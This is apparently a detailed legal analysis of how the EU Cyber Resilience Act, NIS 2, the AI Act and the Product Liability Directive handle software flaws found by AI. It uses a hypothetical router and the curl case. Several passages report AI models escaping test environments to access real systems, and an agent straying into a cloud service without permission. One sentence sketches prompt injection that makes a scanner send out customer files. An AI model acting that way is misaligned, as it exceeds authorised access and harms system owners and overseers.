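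Under Recital 34, a manufacturer can exercise due diligence by checking whether a component has the CE marking, receives regular security updates or has flaws listed in public databases, or by running additional tests. The invented company will not find a CE marking on the compression library, because the volunteer does not place it on the market. It can check the update history and the databases. It should probably also test the library, which processes data from strangers, so a mistake there is dangerous. A component that only draws icons would need less attention.

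Suppose that in January 2028 an AI scan of the router suggests that a malformed file can make the library write beyond the memory reserved for it. An engineer reproduces the problem on a test router. The company has now identified a vulnerability in a component, and several things follow:

1. It must report the vulnerability to the volunteer who maintains the library.
2. It must handle the flaw in its own routers like any other, even if the volunteer is on holiday or never answers.
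3. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the volunteer, where appropriate in machine-readable form.
4. It must eventually publish a description of the flaw, which will also tell attackers about every other product that contains the library. The company should therefore agree a date with the volunteer, and this seems to be a justified case for delaying publication.

The company does not have to persuade the volunteer to accept its fix, but it has a good reason to try. If the next version of the library still contains the flaw, the company must reapply its fix to every update for the rest of the support period.

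Article 13(6) applies to a vulnerability "in a component", whether or not anyone can exploit it in the finished product. If the router never runs the faulty function, the company can postpone the repair, but under the article's wording it should still tell the volunteer, because another manufacturer's product may use that function. The duty covers only vulnerabilities, so the company does not have to forward unconfirmed AI findings. Sending them all to the volunteer would pass on work that the Act assigns to the company.

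Most news about components will go from open-source projects to manufacturers, when a project publishes a flaw and a fix. In Bressers's podcast, Thompson distinguished reports of attacks from the 300 automatic alerts about outdated components that a developer may receive. Such alerts do not trigger the 24-hour deadline, though from December 2027 the manufacturer will have to assess them. If attackers are exploiting the library, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre tells manufacturers to report once they confirm that their product is "affected". This could be a broader duty than the one in the Commission's guidance, which applies only when the manufacturer's own product has been attacked.

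### What happened to curl, the Internet Bug Bounty and the Linux kernel

The duty to report flaws to open-source projects has not yet taken effect, but these projects already receive large numbers of AI-generated reports. The best-documented case is the data-transfer tool curl.

Curl had paid rewards for reports of vulnerabilities since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. By Stenberg's account, the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. In one 16-hour period in January 2026, curl received seven reports, none of which described a vulnerability. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would give people less reason to submit unchecked reports.

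Such reports take a lot of time to handle. Stenberg said in July 2025 that curl's security team had seven members, and that each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours. On those figures, the seven reports in January took between about 10 and 84 person-hours. If 5% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, the team spends at least 30 person-hours on reports for each real one.

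Bounties and AI were only part of the problem. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, which led the project to make about fifty fixes. Most of the fixes had no security consequences, but the list was useful because Rogers understood what the tools had found.

In March 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which pooled companies' money to reward people who found flaws in widely used open-source software. The programme had paid out more than $1.5 million. HackerOne's stated reason, unlike Stenberg's, was that AI had made discovery so much faster that projects could no longer keep up with the repairs. The programming platform Node.js, which had relied on the programme to fund its rewards, stopped paying them.

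By then the quality of the reports was improving. Willy Tarreau helps to handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in most home routers. In the spring of 2026 he said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to around ten a week, with AI-generated nonsense making up the increase. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten a day, at least eleven times the original rate. Most of these were correct, and the kernel team had to bring in more maintainers. Stenberg also reported that spring that the nonsense had largely disappeared and that good reports were arriving faster than ever.

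Curl's later figures fit this account. The project confirmed 24% of the reports it had assessed from Anthropic's scanner, about five times the share of genuine reports in 2025. A single batch from one source may not be typical.

Better reports do not necessarily mean less work. A maintainer can close a nonsensical report within minutes once it is clear that its author was careless, but a correct one needs a fix, a test, a release and often a public notice. Tarreau also saw duplicates every day for the first time, because different people were finding the same flaw with similar tools. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that these duplicates had made the security list almost unmanageable.

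### Thousands of manufacturers and one library

From December 2027, manufacturers will add to these reports because the law will require them to. Suppose 500 manufacturers use the compression library, and each scans it with a similar AI system and confirms the same ten vulnerabilities. The volunteer would receive 5,000 reports. If it takes 15 minutes to recognise a duplicate, reading them all would take 1,250 hours, or almost eight months of full-time work. These numbers are invented, and the manufacturers would not all run their scans in the same week. But Article 13(6) has no exception for vulnerabilities that somebody else has already reported, and manufacturers cannot see the first reports because they stay confidential under coordinated disclosure.

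The Act does not require the volunteer to answer these companies, and the open-source licence normally excludes any warranty. A volunteer who cannot cope with the reports may ignore them or abandon the library, and each manufacturer would then have to maintain its own copy.

There are also reasons to expect some benefit. A manufacturer's duty to report a flaw begins only after it has confirmed the flaw, which the people who sent curl its worst reports had not done. Manufacturers also have engineers and test equipment. They must repair their own products anyway, and a company that has written a fix must share it. If even one of the 500 sends a good fix early and the volunteer publishes it within days, later scans will run on corrected code and most of the 5,000 reports will never be written.

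The result will probably depend on the project. The kernel can recruit more maintainers, and many large companies pay people to work on it. A library with one volunteer has nobody to recruit, and a few dozen correct reports could be more than that person can handle. The Act's reporting requirement for manufacturers does not distinguish between these projects. Small projects are therefore at the greatest risk, although manufacturers depend on them just as much.

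### Possible remedies

A report that includes a tested fix saves the maintainer the most work. The Act requires a manufacturer to share a fix only if it has developed one, and the manufacturer may solve its own problem differently, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature. Routers often contain old versions of libraries, and a fix written for an old version may not work in the current one. AI can help to adapt the fix, but the maintainer still has to review the result, and a plausible patch with a hidden mistake can take longer to review than a report takes to read. Manufacturers could agree to send only fixes that they have tested on the current version.

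Duplicate reports are harder to prevent while reports are secret. Torvalds's answer was to treat flaws found with AI as public from the start, reasoning that others have probably found them too, and to ask finders to send patches. This would let a manufacturer see that somebody had already reported a flaw, but it would also reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix existed. The argument for openness is stronger when any common AI tool can find the flaw than when finding it took an unusual model or weeks of work. A published flaw also counts as known, so it could stop a router company's next shipment.

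A shared, confidential register would avoid this choice by letting manufacturers check whether a flaw was already listed before writing to the maintainer. ENISA's platform could in principle provide this once it accepts voluntary reports, but nobody has given it that task, and the register would be another store of unpatched flaws. A steward could also filter out duplicate reports for its own projects.

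Under Article 25, the Commission may set up voluntary programmes for attesting that open-source software meets some or all of the Act's requirements, but it has no obligation or deadline to do so. Developers, users and manufacturers could start or pay for such an assessment (recital 21). If 500 manufacturers used the same component, one attestation could replace their separate checks under Article 13(5), and they could share the cost. An attestation would go out of date as AI systems found new flaws, and it would not fix them. Manufacturers might press volunteers to obtain one, although the Act places no obligations on the volunteers.

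In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others for open-source security, partly to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. When it launched Project Glasswing in April, Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using its model. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the $12.5 million would pay about 83 engineers for one year. That would help considerably if they worked on a few dozen important projects, but there are millions of open-source libraries. Scanning with the credits produces more findings, and maintainers have yet to fix most of the flaws that Anthropic has already reported. Paying people to review reports and fix flaws would do more to reduce that backlog.

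The European Commission announced the EU's own remedy, the Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign, in its July action plan. ENISA will draw up a preliminary list of open-source components that matter to critical infrastructure, such as energy or health. A voluntary scheme will then match projects with sponsors, who will lend them skilled people or AI tools. The sponsors could be governments, infrastructure operators or manufacturers. ENISA will also compile a catalogue of AI-based services for repairing flaws.

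ENISA has until the end of December to launch the first pilot, and the plan does not specify a budget or the number of projects. The design is sensible because it supplies people to work with maintainers rather than only finding more flaws. Its weakness is that sponsorship is voluntary, so each manufacturer that uses a library can wait for another to sponsor it. The Commission says it will expand the campaign if the pilot succeeds, and will use the results to help design a separate funding instrument for open-source maintenance.

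The Act could help identify which projects need sponsors. Under Article 13(25), authorities may ask manufacturers of certain products for their software bills of materials and use them to assess how much the EU depends on particular components. An EU-wide count would show which libraries maintained by one person are used in thousands of products, something their maintainers often do not know.

### Whether the manufacturer model fits

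Open-source foundations strongly opposed the Act as the Commission first proposed it in 2022. The Python Software Foundation warned in 2023 that it could be liable for any product containing its code, even if it had earned nothing from that product. Legislators responded by adding the steward category and clarifying the exemption for non-commercial software. In April 2024 seven foundations, including the Apache, Eclipse, Python and Rust foundations, announced that they would work together on common security specifications.

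Some foundations now offer stewardship as a service. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, says it can give projects legal and administrative support and keep them from accidentally moving from one legal category to another. According to its playbook for stewards, not every project needs a steward. Most projects do not have one, according to heise online's summary of a white paper on stewards by a working group that foundations set up to deal with the Act. The white paper also does not settle which country's authority supervises a steward in complicated cases.

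CPANSec, the security group for the Perl programming language's software archive, told the Commission that no organisation in its community naturally fits the definition of a steward. Many volunteers publish independently in the archive, which has existed since 1995. They have no duties under the Act, because individuals who give software away are exempt, but manufacturers who use their code have no organisation to deal with. CPANSec therefore wants due diligence to include steps that support a project's long-term survival. Recital 34 suggests that manufacturers check whether a component receives regular updates, but not that they help if the updates are about to stop.

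Other critics object to the idea of a supply chain itself. The developer Thomas Depierre argued in the 2022 essay *I Am Not a Supplier* that maintainers cannot be treated as suppliers because they have no contract with the companies that use their code. The Act largely accepts this, because it places the duties on the company that sells the product. But Article 13(6) still relies on there being a maintainer who can receive a report and act on it. An abandoned library may not have one, in which case the manufacturer itself will have to repair, replace or remove the code.

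According to Brussels Signal (2025), contributors have also warned that the EU's reliance on formal standards for the detailed rules could shift decisions from developers to large institutions. Companies can pay staff to attend standards committees for years, which a volunteer with a full-time job can hardly do. The standards will influence what manufacturers ask of the projects they use.

The exemption for volunteers is reasonable. If the Act had made them repair flaws on a deadline, many would have stopped publishing, and manufacturers would have lost the code. The Act's weakness is that it makes manufacturers responsible for the open-source code they use without requiring them to support the projects that produce it. A manufacturer can comply by reporting a flaw, patching its own product and sharing any fix it wrote, even if the library has one exhausted maintainer. Volunteers could often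 manage without support from manufacturers before AI multiplied the reports they receive.

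## Who is responsible for a vulnerability that AI found

The Cyber Resilience Act places its duties on those who supply a product, so the company that markets a flawed router has to deal with the flaw no matter who found it or how. When an AI system finds a flaw in a library maintained by a volunteer, neither the volunteer nor the person who ran the AI system has any duties under the Act. Other laws apply to the finder, the developer of the AI model and businesses that use the router. A manufacturer that ignores a correct report risks a fine, and for products marketed from 9 December 2026 it may also have to compensate people who suffer harm.

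### The manufacturer, importer and distributor

A manufacturer assumes responsibility for a product's compliance when it draws up the EU declaration of conformity (Article 28(4)). It can appoint an authorised representative to keep documents and deal with authorities, but it cannot give that representative its duties to assess risks and handle vulnerabilities (Article 18).

Suppliers do not take over these duties either. If an AI system finds a flaw in a driver that the example company bought from a chip maker, the company still has to protect its routers. The chip maker may have duties of its own, because the Act covers components sold separately, but the router company can't wait for the chip maker to act. The law firm BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act Is Rewriting the Rules of Digital Products Safety* (2025) advises manufacturers to write supplier contracts that require prompt disclosure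 of vulnerabilities, with deadlines that fit the Act's.

An importer brings a product from outside the EU onto the EU market. From December 2027, before doing so, it must check that the manufacturer has assessed the product's conformity, prepared the technical documentation and affixed the CE marking. A distributor, such as a shop, has fewer checks to make, mainly of the CE marking and the accompanying documents. Both must inform the manufacturer without undue delay when they learn of a vulnerability. If the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, they must also inform the market surveillance authorities immediately.

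These duties can apply to someone who uses AI to find a flaw. If a chain of electronics shops scans the routers it sells with an AI tool and confirms a flaw, it must tell the manufacturer because it is a distributor. A student who finds the same flaw with the same tool has no such duty.

A researcher whose correct report goes unanswered could therefore send it to the importer. Under Article 19(3), an importer with reason to believe that the product or the manufacturer's processes do not comply may not bring more units onto the market until they do. One unanswered email would hardly be reason enough, but a series of well-documented reports might be. Sending the report to a shop is less useful, because a shop's duties under Article 20 depend on the information it has, and few shops could assess a technical report.

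An importer or distributor that sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on all the manufacturer's duties (Article 21). Under Article 22, anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the part affected by the change, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

If the manufacturer goes out of business, the importer and distributors who learn of it must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the users. The Act does not oblige anyone to take over the repairs.

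### The person or company running the AI

The Act does not require a finder to report a flaw, to keep it secret until there is a fix, or to check that the AI system was right. Voluntary reporting adds no obligations, but Article 15(5) does not limit criminal investigations, so a report does not protect a finder who broke the law to discover the flaw.

A company that sells a bug-finding tool for customers to install is a manufacturer under the Act, like the seller of any other software. Its duties concern flaws in the tool itself. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a program's source code that make an AI scanner send out the customer's files. The vendor would have to fix that flaw, and report it if attackers exploited it. The Act does not make the vendor responsible for a flaw that the scanner missed in another company's router.

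Many such tools send the code to an AI model on a remote server. If the vendor developed that service for the tool, it is part of the product, like the router's cloud service. Recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so it seems to exclude another company's general-purpose model. BCLP lists software-as-a-service platforms among the products the Act covers, but recital 12 supports this only for services that a product needs to work, not for a scanner that exists only as a website.

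### What AI developers promise when they find flaws

The Act sets no rules for finders, so AI developers' own policies matter a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for handling flaws they find in other people's software. Google's best-known rules are those of Project Zero, its security research team, which now uses AI to search for flaws.

| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
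|---|---|---|---|
| When it publishes | After 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, with up to 14 more on request if a fix is under way | No fixed date; usually only with the maker's consent | After 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Aims for 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent | After 7 days |
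| Check before sending | A human security researcher generally confirms the finding | A security engineer reviews it | High standards for reproducing the flaw and showing its impact; no stated rule on human review |
| If the maker does not answer | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or inform public authorities | Publishes at the deadline |
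| Once there is a fix | Generally waits 30 days before giving full technical details | Usually still seeks consent | Publishes on the original date, unless the maker asks for an earlier one |

The table draws on Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. All three can change their rules or make exceptions. OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract and that nobody can rely on it.

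Project Zero's rule is the strictest because the disclosure date no longer depends on whether a fix exists. Until November 2026, a manufacturer that met the 90-day deadline got another 30 days for users to install the update. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so the extra 30 days of secrecy protected users less than they seemed to. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with manufacturers over each one.

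Anthropic still waits after a fix is released before publishing details, but it has shortened the wait from 45 days to 30. Waiting is better for owners of home routers, which may go weeks without an update. How much it protects them depends on how quickly criminals can analyse the update without the published details, and according to Project Zero they need hardly any help.

Before Project Zero shortened its deadline for repairs, manufacturers raised three objections to a sudden cut. It would expose flaws while companies were still learning to repair faster. It might also lead them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, or to stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in two steps. This eases the worry about a sudden change but does little about the order of repairs.

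That objection matters because the Act expects manufacturers to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Suppose Project Zero reports a moderately serious flaw in the invented router on 10 January 2028 and will publish the details on 9 February. The company had planned to spread its 53 less urgent repairs over more than two months, and now has to make this one sooner. Annex I gives no number of days for a repair, so in practice finders may set the deadline. The company could justify the change of order, since a flaw becomes more dangerous once its details are public.

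Finders also have to deal with makers who don't respond. Anthropic's dashboard shows no recorded reply from maintainers for 1,452 (about 29%) of the 5,087 flaws reported to them by 2 November, though some of those reports were recent. On 16 November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to deal with serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, after which it will publish them. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the deadline these flaws had already passed was three times as long as the new one.

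OpenAI's approach depends more on coordination. *Patch the Planet* describes two months in which OpenAI worked with maintainers and security companies on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and prepared protections before the flaws became public. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has turned the experience into a five-stage plan in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The security company Wiz found the same PHP flaws independently, so there was already a risk during those two months that others would find them too. A policy without a deadline gives slow makers little reason to hurry, though it suits those working hard on a fix.

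One exception to human checking is Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, built for projects that already keep up with verified reports. According to Zorz, Anthropic has not said which publication deadline applies to the scanner's findings. Reports from the general public come with no such safeguards. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed Google's reviewers until the company stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. From December 2027, a manufacturer can still end its rewards but must keep a contact address for reports about its products.

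### National disclosure policies and the risk of prosecution

A finder who cannot reach a manufacturer can ask a public authority for help. The NIS 2 Directive requires each Member State to adopt a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and to designate a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) as coordinator. Under Article 12, this CSIRT acts as a trusted intermediary that can contact the manufacturer, help the finder, negotiate when to publish and coordinate the response to flaws that affect several companies. People can ask to report anonymously.

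Help Net Security's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is now an EU obligation* is an interview with Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's vulnerability services. Despite the title, Carvalho says the directive puts the obligation on the CSIRT, which must receive reports, and not on companies. This slightly understates companies' obligations. Article 21 of the directive lists vulnerability handling and disclosure among the security measures that important organisations must take, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy.

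The coordinators may find it hard to negotiate with finders who publish automatically. Project Zero, for example, has granted five exceptions in 12 years. In its July action plan, the European Commission calls for updated national policies, revised guidance from the group of national authorities that advises on the directive, and a review of whether the international standards behind these policies are still suitable.

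A finder's main legal risk comes from criminal law. Directive 2013/40/EU requires Member States to punish intentionally accessing an information system "without right" by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. It contains no general exception for research. A researcher who buys the hypothetical router and lets an AI system attack it at home has not accessed anyone else's system. Trying the attack on a stranger's router or on the company's cloud service may be an offence.

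AI agents make this line easier to cross by accident. An agent told to test the router might follow its connection into the cloud service without asking, much as OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. The directive covers intentional access, so the researcher may not have committed an offence under it, but national law can be stricter and the company could still claim damages. Anthropic searches closed-source software for vulnerabilities only when it has authorisation.

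Researchers who mean well can still be punished. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password found in a company's software to open a database, which turned out to expose the data of hundreds of thousands of online shoppers. Belgian law, by contrast, has since 2023 protected researchers who test without permission if they act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, report the flaw promptly and do not publish it without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement. NIS 2 encourages other EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but does not require them to.

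A manufacturer can remove part of the risk by giving permission in its disclosure policy. The invented company could allow tests of its cloud service within stated limits. It can't permit anyone to break into routers that its customers own.

### The developer of the AI model

A company that develops an AI model has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for flaws that others use the model to find. The EU's AI Act regulates the model instead. It places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

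Under Article 55 of the AI Act, these developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, which include misuse for cyberattacks
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and intrusion

The duty to reduce risks can justify restricting access to a model's hacking abilities. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show compliance, mentions releasing a model in stages. The Commission has promised a "blueprint" by the end of December with criteria for granting access to European organisations shut out by such limits. The blueprint will not oblige developers to follow these criteria.

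If criminals use a model to find the flaw in the invented router, the question under the AI Act is whether the model's developer took adequate precautions. The Act does not require the developer to warn the router company or pay the victims. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for a separate law on liability for AI, so to get compensation from the developer, victims would mostly have to rely on national law and prove that the developer's fault caused their loss. Proving this would be difficult if the criminals could have used several other models.

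Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, examine it, require safety measures and restrict its sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first use of these powers may concern AI systems that escaped from tests. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a disclosure of 30 July about three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. OpenAI's case was the one at Hugging Face. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.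 At that point it had not yet opened any.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption would not cover tests of a model already on the market. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an accidental escape. The lawyers' argument is therefore reasonable for an unreleased model.

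### The business that uses the product

The Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on customers. A hotel that never updates its routers does not break the Act, although it may break the GDPR if criminals then steal its guests' data.

NIS 2 sets stricter rules for medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as hospitals, energy suppliers and waterworks. They must manage the security risks of the products they use, including known flaws and the practices of their suppliers. They must also report significant incidents to their national authority or CSIRT, with an early warning within 24 hours. If attackers enter a hospital's network through the invented router after the company has released a fix, the hospital has to report the incident and may have to explain why it had not installed the update. For the most important organisations, national law must set a maximum fine of at least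 €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that public and private buyers may set stricter security requirements than the Act does for the products they buy. A hospital could require the invented company to show the results of its latest AI scan, or to repair serious flaws within 14 days, whereas the Act sets no firm deadline for repairs.

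### Fines for an ignored report

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that leaves correct reports unread breaches its duty to handle vulnerabilities. The maximum fine depends on the kind of breach.

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's main duties, including handling vulnerabilities and reporting attacks | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover |
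| Most other duties, including those of importers and distributors | €10 million or 2% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority | €5 million or 1% |

These are upper limits. Member States write the detailed penalty rules, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how large the company is. The percentage matters only for companies with an annual turnover above €600 million, where 2.5% exceeds €15 million. If the invented company had a turnover of €8 million, the maximum fine would be almost twice that, and an authority could hardly call it proportionate.

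Under Article 64(10), authorities may not fine microenterprises or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These companies can still be fined for failures involving the 72-hour notification, the final report or the duty to repair flaws, so the exemption would not help the invented company if it had ignored a correct report. Article 64(10) also exempts open-source software stewards from all administrative fines under the Act.

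The exemptions were uncertain until July 2025, when the EU corrected a wrong cross-reference. The original text lifted the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64, but the fines for late reports are in paragraph 2. ComplexDiscovery points out that anyone who reads the uncorrected version will conclude that authorities can fine a steward for reporting late.

It is less clear whether authorities can fine anybody before 11 December 2027. The reporting duty has applied since September, but Article 71, which sets the Act's start dates, does not bring forward Article 64, which covers fines. ComplexDiscovery concludes from the text that the Act's fines start 15 months after the duty, but knows of no authority that has confirmed this. The opposing argument is that legislators can't have wanted to make reporting compulsory without a penalty for failing to report. EU law also generally obliges Member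 States to enforce EU rules effectively, so a country might introduce its own penalties for the interval.

The textual reading is stronger. Article 71 lists the provisions that apply early, and a penalty needs a clear legal basis. A company that files a late report this month therefore probably can't be fined under Article 64, even after December 2027, because the breach will already be over. Never filing is riskier, because an authority could argue that the breach was still going on when Article 64 began to apply.

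### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Fines go to the state, but people who suffer harm can claim compensation under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies through national law to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It covers software as well as hardware, but not open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

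Under the old rules, a court judged a product as it was when it went on the market. Freshfields explains that under the new rules, a manufacturer can remain responsible for as long as it can still update the product. It generally can't argue in its defense that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a faulty update or the lack of a security update it could have supplied.

The Directive applies a year before the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to repair, which creates an odd period in between:

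| Date a router is placed on the market | Must the company report attacks? | Must it repair flaws under the Act? | Can a missing update lead to compensation under the new Directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 December 2026 | Yes | No, unless it substantially modifies the router after 11 December 2027 | No |
| 9 December 2026 to 10 December 2027 | Yes | No, with the same exception | Yes |
| From 11 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

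The Act would not oblige the invented company to act on a correct AI report about a router that goes on the market in March 2027. If the company ignored the report and criminals then used the flaw, it might still have to pay. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to read the vulnerability reports they receive well before December 2027.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the hotel would have to rely on its contract or on other national rules. The Directive covers death, injury to body or mental health, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used professionally and the defective product itself. If criminals got in through the router and wiped a family's photo archive, the family could claim the cost of recovering it. If they stole a password and emptied a bank account, the Directive would not cover the loss because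 it is purely financial, as are many of the losses people fear from a hacked router.

Where the Directive does apply, it favours the injured person in several ways. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which could include the ignored report. If the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help the claimant win the case. The criminal's part in the damage does not reduce what the company owes. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer.

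A company can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member States may remove this defence in some circumstances, and AI weakens it where it remains. The test is whether the defect was objectively discoverable, regardless of what the company knew. If a widely available model could have found the flaw in the network name field, the company would struggle to use the defence even if it had never run such a model. The remark by ENISA's Hans de Vries about companies that should have seen a problem therefore fits product liability better than it fits the Act.

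According to Freshfields, a consistent record of why a company postponed each repair can support its defence. The record should help most with a fine, because the authority considers the company's conduct. In a compensation claim, it may show that the company judged the risk sensibly, but that does not excuse a defect that injured somebody.

### Four outcomes for the invented router

Each of these cases concerns a hypothetical router placed on the market in January 2028, when the Act and the Directive both apply in full. "Covered damage" means damage for which the Directive allows a claim.

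| Case | Manufacturer | Finder | Owner who suffers harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores a correct AI report | Breaches its duty to handle vulnerabilities; risks a fine and an order to correct or recall the router; must still report any attack it learns of | Has no further duty; may publish, or ask a CSIRT to step in | Can claim for covered damage, because the company could have supplied an update |
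| It acts on a false AI report | Breaches nothing, but bears the cost of the wasted work and is responsible for any fault in the needless update | Has no liability under the Act; may be liable under national law for deliberate deception | Can claim if the update causes covered damage; the seller normally has to repair or replace a router that stops working |
| The finder publishes a flaw before the fix | Must act faster, for example with a workaround; normally can't ship new units with the flaw if attackers could realistically use it; reports to the authorities only once it has reliable evidence of an attack | Does not breach the Act; may be liable under national law, especially if the testing was illegal | Can probably claim for covered damage even if the company was still working on a fix |
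| Nobody ever looked for the flaw | Does not breach the ban on known flaws; may have breached the duty to test | There is none | Can claim for covered damage unless the company proves that nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time |
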